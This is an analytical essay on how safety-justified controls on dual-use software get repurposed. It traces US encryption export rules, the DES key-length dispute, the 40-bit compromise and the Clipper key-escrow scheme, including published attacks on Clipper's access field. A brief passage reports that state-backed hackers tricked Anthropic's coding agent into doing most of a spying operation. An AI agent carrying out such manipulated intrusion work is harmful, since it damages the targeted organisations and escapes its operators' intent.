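# How safety-justified controls on dual-use software get repurposed: encryption policy and frontier AI

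## What a software control is and how one gets repurposed

A software control is a legal or technical restriction on who may have, use or pass on a piece of software. Governments have aimed such controls mainly at dual-use software, which has ordinary uses as well as harmful or military ones, and have nearly always justified them on safety grounds. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, has the longest record of such controls. The United States classed encryption with weapons during the Cold War, restricted its export through the 1990s and relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000. The same family of export laws has since been extended to hacking tools, AI chips and, in June 2026, AI models already on sale, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign person its two most advanced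 models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes that order as "ostensibly" a response to fears of cyber attack.

When a government adopts a control for safety, who ends up holding it, and what do they use it for? The holder is the body that decides in practice how the control applies, which may not be the body named in law. For example, a department may sign every licence but routinely defer to another agency that reviews the applications first.

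### Dual-use items, export licences and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that licenses most American dual-use exports, under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's section on "dual use" items defines them as items with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The definition depends on what an item can do, not on what a buyer wants it for, so a program useful to both a bank and an army is dual-use even when the bank is buying. The rules also extend beyond dual-use items to any item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively, and officials have a good deal of discretion in deciding what warrants control.

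An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person, or to give them access to it. The exporter applies, and officials consider the item, the destination and the buyer before approving the application, refusing it, or approving it with conditions. Because officials can refuse a sale, they can also set terms for allowing it.

Under BIS's definition of *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write and read, but not object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* page, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical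 information. A foreign graduate student may operate a controlled instrument in an American laboratory without a licence, according to the University of Pittsburgh, but need one to read its source code. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports* page, there are exemptions for permanent residents, for people with protected status, such as refugees, and for fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

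### Ciphers, keys and key length

A cipher is a procedure for turning readable text into scrambled text and back. The designers of modern ciphers usually publish the procedure, so the protection depends on the key, a secret number that the procedure takes in along with the message. The key's length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in it. An attacker who has no faster method tries every key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

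Take a machine that tries a billion keys a second. It gets through every 40-bit key, about 1.1 trillion of them, in some 18 minutes. For 41 bits it needs 37 minutes. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and the same search now lasts more than two years. At 128 bits it lasts about 10²² years. (On average the attacker hits the right key halfway through, which halves every figure and changes little. The arithmetic also holds only where trying every key is the best attack; public-key ciphers, which rest on hard problems in arithmetic, need much longer keys for the same strength.)

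Encryption, unlike most technologies, gave officials a single number, key length, that sets how hard a product is to break. A cap on key length determines who can afford a machine that reads the traffic, while the product keeps working and its user notices nothing. The cap's effect also changes without anyone revising it, because each time computers double in speed, a key of fixed length loses the equivalent of one bit of strength.

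### What officials have meant by safety

In the early decades, "safety" meant national security, which for encryption meant keeping foreign governments' messages readable. Later it meant public safety, the ability of police with a warrant to listen to a suspect's calls or open a phone, and then the protection of children from abusers who trade images over encrypted services. With AI, it has come to include catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. These dangers have different victims, and different agencies deal with them. A control introduced to address one can later be justified by another without any change to its text.

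Many officials who asked for controls believed in the danger and were right to, so their appeal to safety was not a pretext. Signals intelligence had mattered a great deal in the Second World War, and police sometimes hold a valid warrant for a phone they cannot read. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had tricked its coding agent into doing most of the work of a spying operation against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the episode in some detail.

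However, the sincerity of the people who write a rule tells us little about how it will be used ten years later, because other people often apply it. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen base much of their account of institutional change in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) on that gap. Designers cannot foresee every situation, rules are never precise enough to cover them all, and enforcers have to decide how and when to apply them.

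### A test for repurposing

A control is repurposed when people use it for a purpose other than the one its adopters first gave, and the adopters have not approved the new use. Without these two conditions, the term would cover any use that a critic dislikes.

Suppose Congress restricts exports of a program to keep it from foreign armies, and some years later votes to use the same licences against drug cartels. Congress has then extended the control, whether or not that was wise. If the licensing office instead decides on its own to refuse sales on drug grounds under the old text, it has repurposed the control. Sales that exporters lose because of a control are not evidence of either, unless someone is using the control to cause those losses.

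The test for repurposing is based on the recorded reason for a control, not on what officials privately wanted. If officials pursued a different aim from the beginning, they were repurposing the control from the day it took effect. The recorded reason is easier to establish because statutes, preambles and testimony survive, while motives mostly have to be guessed.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, "national security" can cover almost anything, so the comparison has to use the most specific reason the adopters gave. In ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, proposes a similar yardstick for the vague idea of the public interest: the statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld when someone contested them. Second, the executive sometimes adopts a control by itself, and can then approve a new purpose with only a signature. American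 export rules have operated this way for long periods. The Export Administration Act, the older statute behind them, was not permanent, and BIS notes that when it lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order under an emergency-powers law. Such an order renews the control for the reason already on record and approves a new purpose only if it names one. Even then, the approval has had far less scrutiny than a vote in Congress.

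### Four ways a control changes hands or ends

A control can be repurposed when its holder widens its use, another agency takes it over, companies shape it to their advantage, or an outsider breaks in and uses it. Scholars have studied each of the first three under its own name, and that research has standards of evidence worth borrowing.

Critics usually call the widening of a system's use function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The change is one of kind, though it looks like more of the same, and people who call it creep are demanding a debate that nobody held. Since the definition concerns data-processing systems, it suits a database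 of stored keys better than a licensing rule. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that Koops and others treat creep as an exception, when people should expect it because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, whether anyone has to approve a new use matters more than whether the use is a surprise.

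The nearest term for a takeover by a new agency or coalition is conversion, from a classification of institutional change that Streeck and Thelen set out in 2005 and Mahoney and Thelen later adopted. In conversion, the rules stay formally the same while people interpret and enact them in new ways. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress meant the Act to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and used it against unions.

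Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where officials have wide discretion over a rule and opponents have little power to block a change in how it works. Where opponents are equally weak but officials have little discretion, reformers tend to replace the rule outright. Export licensing seems well suited to conversion because officials decide case by case and refused exporters have had little recourse to the courts. The same scheme distinguishes conversion from two other changes that people often confuse with repurposing. In drift, the rule stays the same while circumstances change, as when computers get faster but a key-length cap is not raised. In layering, someone adds new rules on top of the old ones, which is roughly what an openly voted extension does.

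Conversion is not always a corruption. Congress made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak in 1964, more or less deliberately. Its staff worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law expansively, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Whether this counts as repurposing depends on how narrowly one reads the reason Congress gave, and I suspect people who like the result read it broadly.

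Repurposing by companies falls under regulatory capture. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. One of his examples was the United States' limits on oil imports, which were justified by national defence and which he estimated cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. If defence were the goal, he wrote, a tariff would have been cheaper, since the Treasury would have kept the profits. A cash subsidy would have drawn in new refiners to share it, whereas quotas reserved the gain for existing firms. Small refiners did best relative to their size. In late 1959 the smallest received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

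This is suggestive, but it infers a policy's purpose from its effects, and nearly every policy benefits somebody. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest, and show that the special interest acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Stigler's treatment of the quotas shows clearly who gained but gives little evidence of what the refiners did to get them. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not admitted a single new trunk airline since 1938, only comes close to meeting the standard, and Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the evidence there too. They are also careful with a famous 1892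 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to use the new federal railway commission rather than destroy it. The letter proves that one interested man expected capture, but not that the commission went along.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced the regulation's public benefit but not eliminated it. A weakly captured control can therefore still be worth having. Their definition refers to industry, though they allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, can also capture regulation. Applying the term to an intelligence service or a political faction extends their usage, but the three standards still apply fairly well.

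Technical controls, unlike licensing rules, can be broken into. If a product is built so that officials can open it, anyone who learns how can open it too. None of the scholarly terms quite fits such a break-in, which is an ordinary security failure except that a government asked for the weak point.

### The four questions

Whatever the decade or the technology, the same four questions sort one episode from another.

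1. What reason did the adopters give, in the most specific words they used?
2. Who held the control in practice, whatever the statute provided?
3. What did the holder use it for, judging by what it granted and refused, and by what it asked for in return?
4. What ended the control, or kept it alive? Survival alone is poor evidence of capture. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that large firms, once they had paid to meet federal cotton-dust limits, stopped asking for changes because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also last through inertia, through the many points at which American politics can block a change, or because the public wants it.

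## Encryption treated as a weapon, 1949 to 1992

At the start of the Cold War almost nobody but governments bought cipher machines. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the few civilian devices, such as crude voice scramblers, had about as much to do with military encryption as a glowing watch dial had to do with an atomic bomb. In November 1954 American officials put all encryption, whatever its strength or use, on the list of munitions that needed an export licence. They wanted to keep good ciphers from governments whose messages American code-breakers hoped to read. While armies and embassies were the only serious customers, the rule had little effect on other people.

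### Two lists

The Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide which goods and technical data needed a licence, and largely exempted those decisions from public comment and court review. That year the United States and its allies also set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, whose members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government issued its own licences. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of the seventeen members that also controlled re-exports, meaning onward sales from one foreign country to another.

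Two US departments shared export licensing. The State Department licensed munitions, in later decades under the Arms Export Control Act and the regulations that implemented it, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods under the Export Administration Act. Encryption stayed on the State Department's list long after banks had come to depend on it. The comparison below, which follows the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), shows why software companies wanted their products on Commerce's list.

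| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Broad categories of "inherently military" items | Items that exceed stated performance limits |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a barred country |
| Approval | Usually a licence for each export | Usually one review of the product |
| Time limit | None | 120 days |
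| Equivalent products abroad | State may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

A company could ask the State Department to move a product to the Commerce Department's list through a ruling called commodity jurisdiction. For an encryption product, a favourable ruling often mattered more than any single licence.

### How a company got a licence

In 1991, a company that wanted to sell an office program with built-in encryption in a country such as Germany normally began by talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications. NSA staff offered to look at designs early and to sign nondisclosure agreements. Companies learned in these talks what they would have to change, and some never applied because they learned that their product had no chance of getting a licence. NSA would not promise a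 licence for a product that did not yet exist.

The company then applied to the State Department for either a licence or a commodity jurisdiction ruling. NSA did the technical review. That review determined which list the product belonged on and, if it was a munition, whether it could leave the country, according to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. State checked the result for consistency with NSA's earlier findings and could add its own restrictions for foreign policy reasons. The detailed criteria were generally classified. State did not have to explain a refusal, and the company had no independent body to appeal to.

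NSA officials told the National Research Council's committee that the government approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies did not dispute the figures, but pointed out that they excluded products withdrawn after the preliminary talks and measured time only from the formal filing. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, for fear that NSA would hold it against their next application, so the small number of public complaints was poor evidence that companies were content.

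State held the licensing authority on paper, and NSA held it in practice for technical decisions, but NSA could not make State approve a licence. When an American bank wanted to export encryption to its own branch in China, State delayed the licence because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm took the contract. The National Research Council reports that NSA was sometimes blamed for refusals it had no part in. The delay was not repurposing, because foreign policy is one of the stated aims of the munitions law, although it is hard to see how an American bank's weaker security would have helped anyone in China.

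NSA's approvals fit the purpose of the control fairly well. Banks and foreign subsidiaries of American firms could generally get strong encryption. Products that only checked passwords or detected tampering moved to Commerce's list, because they did not hide messages. NSA held back general-purpose products that would let anyone abroad keep a conversation secret, as one would expect of an agency protecting its ability to listen.

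### The Data Encryption Standard and the researchers

In the 1970s companies and universities began to develop their own strong ciphers, and NSA became involved in work not specifically related to exports. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department laboratory that is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified federal data. NSA evaluated the submissions and reported that none was suitable. The Bureau asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted one of its ciphers at NSA's suggestion. IBM shortened the key on NSA's advice and kept some of its design criteria secret at NSA's request. The Bureau adopted the resulting cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

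IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but DES had a 56-bit one, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of about 4.7 × 10²¹. Nobody could try every 128-bit key, whereas trying every 56-bit key was only very expensive. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, and Diffie had just invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Hellman later recalled the summer of 1977 as "a major fight with NSA" over the standard, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. Other critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden way to read messages without the key.

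The official reviews cleared NSA. GAO reports that staff of the Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that NSA had acted properly and that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. The National Research Council describes a review under Representative Jack Brooks that found IBM had made the changes freely. The Council adds that some of NSA's suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people outside government knew about at the time. NSA's advice thus made brute-force attacks easier, while it seems to have made differential cryptanalysis harder. An agency that wanted a cipher only a very well-funded attacker could break would have given the same advice, though nothing in these reviews shows that this was NSA's intention.

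In 1977 an NSA employee unofficially warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a talk on public-key cryptography by Hellman's Stanford group could violate export law. The talk went ahead after Stanford consulted its lawyers, and NSA disavowed the employee's action, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996).

NSA next took official action under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets a defence agency have the patent office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In 1978 it obtained secrecy orders against George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on a cipher device, and Carl Nicolai, who had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler with partners in Seattle. Neither man worked for the government. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

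Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA's director in 1977, then looked for a more formal way to handle cryptographic research. At NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group on the subject. Diffie and Landau write that NSA hoped for legal power to restrain publication, similar to the power the Energy Department claimed over atomic research. The group proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to NSA before publishing them. This review began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still running in 1996, by which time NSA had requested only a few changes. In 1980 NSA also offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptographic research from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it review every proposal. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the research.

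These attempts to control research mostly failed, because they required researchers' consent or a new law. NSA had more success with federal standards, where it had expertise that NIST, the civilian agency, lacked. NIST began work on a public-key standard in 1982 and dropped it at NSA's request. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress reaffirmed that NIST was in charge of standards for unclassified data. But NIST did not have the staff to evaluate ciphers by itself, and in 1989 it signed an agreement to ask for NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. That year it also asked for help with a standard for generating unguessable DES keys, but gave up the project after NSA disapproved. According to a NIST memorandum that GAO examined, one of NSA's chief concerns was that the standard would help private companies improve their security.

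### The 40-bit deal of 1992

By 1990 American software companies were selling encryption in ordinary shops, inside programs such as the office collaboration package Lotus Notes. That November the president ordered dual-use items on CoCom's lists removed from the US munitions list, unless removal would jeopardise significant national security interests. In 1991 the CoCom countries agreed to drop mass-market software, which anyone can buy off the shelf, from one of their embargo lists. But in April of that year the State and Defense departments agreed to keep encryption software on the munitions list so that NSA could continue to review new products.

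In January 1992 the State Department reversed its position and proposed moving mass-market software to the Commerce Department, with added foreign policy controls, because its officials thought nobody could control a product so widely available. The Defense Department refused, and NSA appealed to an under secretary of state and won. GAO's account of this dispute is the best evidence of who held control, because the department with the legal power to license wanted to give up part of that power and could not.

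Companies instead got a faster procedure, which State wrote into its regulations in July 1992. A mass-market program could move quickly to Commerce's list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The public-key method for exchanging those keys could use numbers of at most 512 bits, and the program had to prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption. To prove that its product complied, a company encrypted a test message with a key from State and sent back the result. State published the technical conditions in a newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

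The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, which is much too short a time to protect personnel records or product plans. But they doubt that NSA liked the figure either. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot do so if it cannot read them. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, the eavesdroppers would have had to store far more than they could sort.

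RSA Data Security gained directly, because RC2 and RC4 were its trade secrets and any manufacturer that wanted the quick route had to license them. Diffie and Landau name the company as a party to the deal, while the NSA chronology reprinted by the National Research Council names the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Either way, a private supplier's gain does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires evidence that the company moved the policy away from its public purpose. The companies had been asking for looser rules than they got.

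### One product for every market

American law did not restrict encryption that Americans bought and used at home, but many of them still got the weaker export version. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a separate domestic product added costs, more for marketing and supporting two versions than for writing the code. The two versions also had to work together, and selling a stronger one at home made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

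Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced two versions. The boxed version for the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys. The downloadable version had to stay within the export limit because foreigners could reach the download site, and it became much more common among Americans because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which domestic users could replace but often did not. To avoid the export rules, distributors of Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, removed all its encryption code, which also hampered the identity checks.

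The controls' domestic effect is well documented, but whether NSA intended it is less certain. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. They were hardly neutral, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. But the National Research Council's committee, after talking with senior officials, listed influence over the commercial development of cryptography as one of the controls' two main purposes. The Federal Bureau of Investigation told the committee that the controls had quite possibly held back the spread and sale of encryption inside the United States. Together with the 1989 memorandum, this evidence makes a fairly strong case that the controls were repurposed, since Congress had passed a law on arms exports and no one had asked it for a law on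 the security of Americans' own computers.

Weak demand at home also helps explain why the export rule had such a large effect there. Most American customers did not want strong encryption badly enough to make it worthwhile for companies to build a domestic version.

### What the delay was worth

NSA's best argument for the control was that each year of delay was worth having, even if the control did not last. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and reduce what they could intercept. But signals intelligence informed military and diplomatic decisions, and a target that stopped sending readable messages might never start again. Since the main threat was encryption in everyday use, slowing down the big American software companies could help even if determined foreigners got strong ciphers elsewhere. This helps explain prosecutors' later interest in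 Philip Zimmermann, whose free program PGP spread over the internet. A few copies abroad would have done little harm to interception, but millions might have.

The National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though it did not say by how many years. American products dominated the market, the rules clearly limited their sale, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into general-purpose software. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Most of the foreign ones did nothing but encrypt, and the committee found serious flaws in several just from reading their brochures, including a British product that accepted a one-character password.

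But few Americans used encryption either, though nobody had restricted what they could buy. The committee therefore thought that low use abroad came from a mixture of the controls and lack of interest. The American comparison is unreliable, because the export rule had also weakened products sold at home. Major powers used their own ciphers, which American rules could not restrict. The delay also left American companies more exposed to foreign spies, and in 1992 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency told Congress that those companies' communications were attractive targets.

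Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but their evidence concerns computers and machine tools, and they describe persistent smuggling even of those. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machinery that made its submarines quieter, and the suppliers kept updating the software on site for two years. The Soviet lag was also partly self-inflicted, because ministries bid against one another for the same smuggled IBM computers.

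CoCom's record therefore supports NSA's case only up to a point. Anyone can copy a smuggled program perfectly, as often as they like, whereas a smuggled computer is a single machine that needs spare parts and engineers. The controls still had an advantage in 1992 because large companies wanted software from a supplier they knew, with support when it broke, and nearly all of those suppliers were American.

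## The Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993 to 1996

The 40-bit limit applied only to exports, and in 1992 the telephone company AT&T was about to sell stronger encryption to Americans. Its Telephone Security Device fitted between the base and the handset of an ordinary telephone and scrambled calls with DES, the 56-bit federal cipher, so police tapping the line would have recorded only noise. William Sessions, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), sent the National Security Council a briefing on the device, *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993). The briefing put the price at about $1,000, half what the government paid for similar secure telephones.

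NSA designed a replacement chip, soon known as Clipper, at the Justice Department's request. It had a stronger cipher than DES but gave the government a way to recover the key to any call. An FBI memo about using the chip in AT&T's device dates from 23 December 1992, a month before Bill Clinton became president, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that obtained the FBI's files. Clinton's White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993. AT&T agreed to adopt the chip, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000 for about $9 million. AT&T recalled the DES version, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), an account from inside the company.

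*Public Encryption Management* (1993), Clinton's White House directive, justified the chip mainly on law enforcement grounds. Encryption protected business secrets and private calls, but it could also frustrate lawful wiretaps. The directive also mentioned that encryption sold abroad could thwart foreign intelligence gathering. It proposed key escrow, in which agents hold copies of encryption keys in advance and can release them to the government.

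### The keys inside the chip

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, so an attacker had about 16.8 million times as many keys to try as with DES. NSA kept the cipher secret, and manufacturers could get it only inside a tamper-resistant chip programmed by a Californian company, Mykotronx. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (NIST, 1994), the notice that made the design a federal standard, explains that anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without the escrow.

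The system had three kinds of key. The two telephones agreed on a new session key at the start of each call and used it to scramble the conversation. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, and all the chips shared a family key.

At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field had three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
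| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Shows which unit key to ask for |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Unlocks the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered field |

The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key before sending it. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a field with a correct checksum, so users could not leave the field out.

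Two escrow agents each kept one 80-bit component of every unit key. Recovering the key meant combining the components with exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. With four-bit numbers, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. An agent who holds only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because the other component could be any of sixteen numbers, each giving a different key.

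A wiretap would have gone as follows:

1. Investigators obtain legal authority, normally a court order, and record the scrambled call together with its access field.
2. They decrypt the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. They certify to both escrow agents that they have authority for the wiretap, and give the serial number and the date on which the authority ends.
4. Each agent sends its component, and a special decryption device combines the two into the unit key.
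5. The device uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

A Clipper chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt every past and future call made with that chip. One industry group raised this in its comments on the standard. NIST replied that the first chips had no technical control against such misuse and that administrative procedures would have to prevent it.

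### A checksum of sixteen bits

NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, prototype cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his findings. The cards fitted into a computer, so he could send data directly to the chip and see what it accepted. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) started from the fact that a receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key. It therefore cannot verify that the serial number and encrypted session key are genuine, and only the checksum protects them.

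Because of the checksum, the card rejected the field when Blaze changed any single bit or reused a field from an earlier session key. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Decrypting a random 128-bit string with the family key gives a random result, whose last part matches the expected checksum once in 65,536 tries on average. Blaze therefore had the sender's own card test random strings until one passed.

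Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so the search took an average of 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the false field and decrypt normally, but investigators who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and key. Blaze built a file-storage program that worked this way, and it behaved like the approved version apart from the delay.

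Blaze acknowledged that 42 minutes is far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, though the delay may not matter for electronic mail or stored files. He measured prototypes and warned that production cards would perform differently. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years. The field had no room for the extra bits, but Blaze suggested sending only 64 bits of the session key and leaving wiretappers to find the other 16 by trial, which would have taken a few seconds.

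NIST (1994) replied that the chip's designers had known about the weakness. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, then accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had tried a 25-bit serial number, but that was too short for several manufacturers to share. A 32-bit serial number and an 80-bit session key left 16 bits for the checksum. NIST maintained that the chip still met its basic aim of giving users very secure communications while letting police benefit from lawful wiretaps. It also argued that people who wanted to evade the escrow would choose something easier, such as a different device or a second layer of encryption. In CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), an AT&T spokesman said the findings concerned possible extensions of the standard and had nothing to do with telephones.

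This was a reasonable defence of Clipper telephones, and Blaze agreed that his methods did not expose anyone's messages. But making it also meant conceding that the escrow worked only on people who made no effort to avoid it.

Frankel and Yung (1995), in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found attacks that a longer checksum would not stop. The receiving chip checked that a field matched the session key, but not that the sender's chip had made the field. They gave two real Clipper chips the same session key and attached the field from chip A to a message from chip B. When encrypting, chip B always chose its own random starting value, which would not have matched A's field. So they ran B in decryption mode, where it accepted A's starting value and field, and fed it zeros. The output was the stream of bits needed to scramble B's message.

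Investigators who intercepted that message would have read A's serial number and asked the agents for A's unit key, although A's owner had no part in the call. Frankel and Yung imagined criminals running a paid telephone line to collect fields from innocent callers. The attacker needs the session key of the earlier call, so the attack is harder when two telephones generate each key jointly, as AT&T's did.

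Two accomplices could also avoid interception without a delay. Each would make a valid field for a decoy key and send it in place of the real field, and the receiver would swap in a genuine field before decrypting. The police would recover the decoy key and hear noise, with no sign of a violation. One proposed remedy for Blaze's attack was to disable a chip after it received too many false fields, but an enemy could then have shut down an honest user's telephone by flooding it with them.

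### Who would have held the keys

The FBI's early plan called for two "disinterested" custodians outside law enforcement, which could be private. In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno instead named two government bodies, NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) says she chose them because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly to requests.

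Splitting the keys would have made it harder for a single corrupt employee to misuse them. But both agents, like the FBI, were part of the executive branch and answered to the president. NIST also depended on NSA for advice on ciphers. The attorney general chose the agents and reviewed the rules for releasing keys, and also headed the department whose investigators would request them. According to a participant's account in *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), Justice officials at a briefing saw no need for legislation on the escrow procedures. The executive could therefore have changed the agents or the rules without asking Congress.

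The rules had already become looser. In the White House's 1993 outline, investigators took the court order itself to the custodians. Under the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994), a federal agency needed only to send a certificate identifying its legal authority, for example by docket number, and the custodians then had to release the components. A government lawyer had to confirm the certificate, but could do so after the release. State and local police faced a stricter rule, because their chief prosecutor had to make the request.

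The Justice Department, and no outside body, had to check that federal investigators lost the ability to decrypt when a wiretap ended. Under the escrow procedures, a violation gave a defendant no ground for excluding evidence from an otherwise lawful wiretap. Wiretap law did not change, so listening without authority remained illegal. But the safeguards specific to the escrow depended almost entirely on the Justice Department, which also wanted the keys.

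### Whether "voluntary" meant voluntary

The government promoted Clipper with its own money, an official standard and the export rules. The Justice Department was to buy telephones with money from a fund of assets seized from criminals. The standard, which NIST published in February 1994, let federal agencies buy escrowed devices without getting a waiver from the DES standard. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. NIST called use of the devices "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies.

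Export rules put more pressure on companies to adopt Clipper. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) allowed the export of Clipper products to most countries, while the government kept its restrictions on the most sophisticated other encryption. Clipper was therefore the easiest strong encryption for an American company to get approved for sale abroad. Officials had justified the State Department's export licences by the need to protect foreign intelligence, but the licences now also gave companies a reason to adopt a domestic wiretapping system. The same statement cited terrorists, drug dealers and the concerns of allied police as reasons for the controls, so the executive had publicly stated the wider purpose, though Congress had not voted on it.

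Critics expected a ban on other encryption to follow. The White House left that possibility open in April 1993, when it said that legal limits on stronger devices were "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. Five industry groups and 200 individuals asked NIST for guarantees against a ban. By February 1994 the White House was saying it had no intention of restricting domestic encryption or requiring a particular technology. That May Raymond Kammer of NIST told Congress that the administration was not seeking a law to restrict domestic encryption "in any way". *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure* reports that the administration had considered possible constitutional violations before deciding against a mandate for private users.

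Papers that EPIC obtained in 1995 show that the agencies behind Clipper had advised that encryption controls would need to be mandatory. On 19 February 1993, two months before the announcement, Sessions sent the National Security Council another briefing, *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), which the FBI, NSA and Justice Department had written together. It concluded that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that ensuring this required "legislation mandating the use of Government approved encryption products" or compliance with government criteria. According to EPIC, an undated FBI report in the same release called for a national policy against cryptography that did not give police real-time access.

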